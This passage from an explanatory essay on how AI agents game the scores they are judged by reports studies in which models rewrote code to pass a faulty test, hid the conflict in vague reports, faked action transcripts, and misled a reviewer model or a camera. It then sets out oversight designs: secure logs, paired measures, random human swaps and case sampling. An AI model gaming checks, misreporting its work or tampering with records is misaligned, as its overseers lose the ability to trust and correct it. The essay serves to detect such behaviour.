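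In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used theories of human crime to study the same problem. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker said to ignore punctuation, but one test required the program to reject a palindrome that contained punctuation. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

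Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. They mostly cheated by writing code to fit the faulty test.

Ozer and Nti predicted that pressure would increase cheating and that a notice about a human auditor would reduce it. Both effects went in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Analyses they had not planned suggest why. Among the three models that cheated, telling the agent it had repeatedly failed raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threatening to shut it down made no difference. The auditor notice cut GPT-5.6's rate from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on the other two models.

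The largest change came from telling the agent that the specification took priority over the tests, and that it should let any test that contradicted the specification fail, and report the conflict. Seven models then made 280 attempts in total without cheating, though five of them had cheated before. This analysis was also unplanned, but an effect of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. A town should therefore tell its program that swimmers' safety comes before the score, and that it may report a missed target. The town can't rely on this instruction alone, because nobody can foresee every conflict between a score and its purpose.

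Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. GPT-5.6 never chose the dishonest option in 200 written dilemmas, but cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks. A model's answers also depend on the rest of the conversation. Ozer and Nti measured how steeply models discounted delayed rewards by having them choose between money now and more money later. A sentence about pressure raised the measured discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, and 12.6-fold when it followed the model's earlier answers to the same questions.

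Both studies put agents in situations where honest work could not meet the target, and a town should test its program the same way. A simulated summer in which two people drown no matter what the program does will test its honesty better than one in which the target is easy to meet.

### Watching the score in use

Once the score is in use, the agent should be unable to edit the records it is based on. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, and at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. In their own experiment, Ozer and Nti kept the record of every action outside the agents' reach. On a beach, the cameras could send their footage straight to the town, and the coroner could report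 the deaths.

Even when records are secure, an agent can cause the events they describe. GPT-5.6 never touched the test file, because changing its own code was enough. A program that pushes a swimmer into the water and then pulls him out can keep an accurate log of rescues. The town therefore needs a paired measure, a second number that would get worse if the agent were gaming the first.

| What the score rewards | Paired measure | Warning sign |
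|---|---|---|
| Rescues | Drownings, and swimmers in trouble per 1,000 visits | Rescues rise but drownings don't fall |
| Fewer readmissions | Deaths in the same 30 days | Readmissions fall and deaths rise |
| Fewer deaths after surgery | Deaths among patients whom surgeons turned away | Deaths fall in one group and rise in the other |
| Waste gas burned | Waste gas made per tonne of product | The waste rate stays at the highest level that earns credits |
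| Deaths below a forecast | The forecasting method's errors at places outside the scheme | Forecasts are too high only inside the scheme |

Deaths are often too rare to give an early warning. If pushing raises the average number of drownings from 1 to 1.4 a summer, nobody will drown in about a quarter of summers. The number of swimmers who get into trouble is much more informative. If the average is 12 a summer, chance variation will usually stay between 5 and 19, so a count of 52 would need an explanation. The cause may be innocent, such as a hot summer or a new sandbank, and the town can check whether neighbouring beaches had a similar increase.

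Another test is to check whether more swimmers get into trouble when the program is on duty. Suppose a human crew replaces the program on 20 randomly chosen days out of 100. If the program isn't causing harm, about 0.12 swimmers a day should get into trouble under either one. If the program pushes 40 people in over its 80 days, its rate will be about 0.62 a day, while the crew's will still be 0.12.

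Reviewing individual cases can catch staging that is too rare to show up in the totals. If 3 of 100 rescues were staged, a random sample of 20 has a 49% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 50 has an 88% chance. The reviewer then has to recognise a staged rescue, which is easier with footage from before the swimmer got into trouble.

The reviewer should look at the footage before reading the agent's account. In Ozer and Nti's study, the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the conflict in 97% of the attempts where they cheated, but only 30% of their reports explained it clearly. Some called the faulty result a "calibration expectation". An AI reviewer can be even easier to mislead. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. The first model began adding comments that claimed impressive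 skills for simple code, and the second copied those claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

One camera angle may not be enough either. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A town could put a second camera at the other end of the pier.
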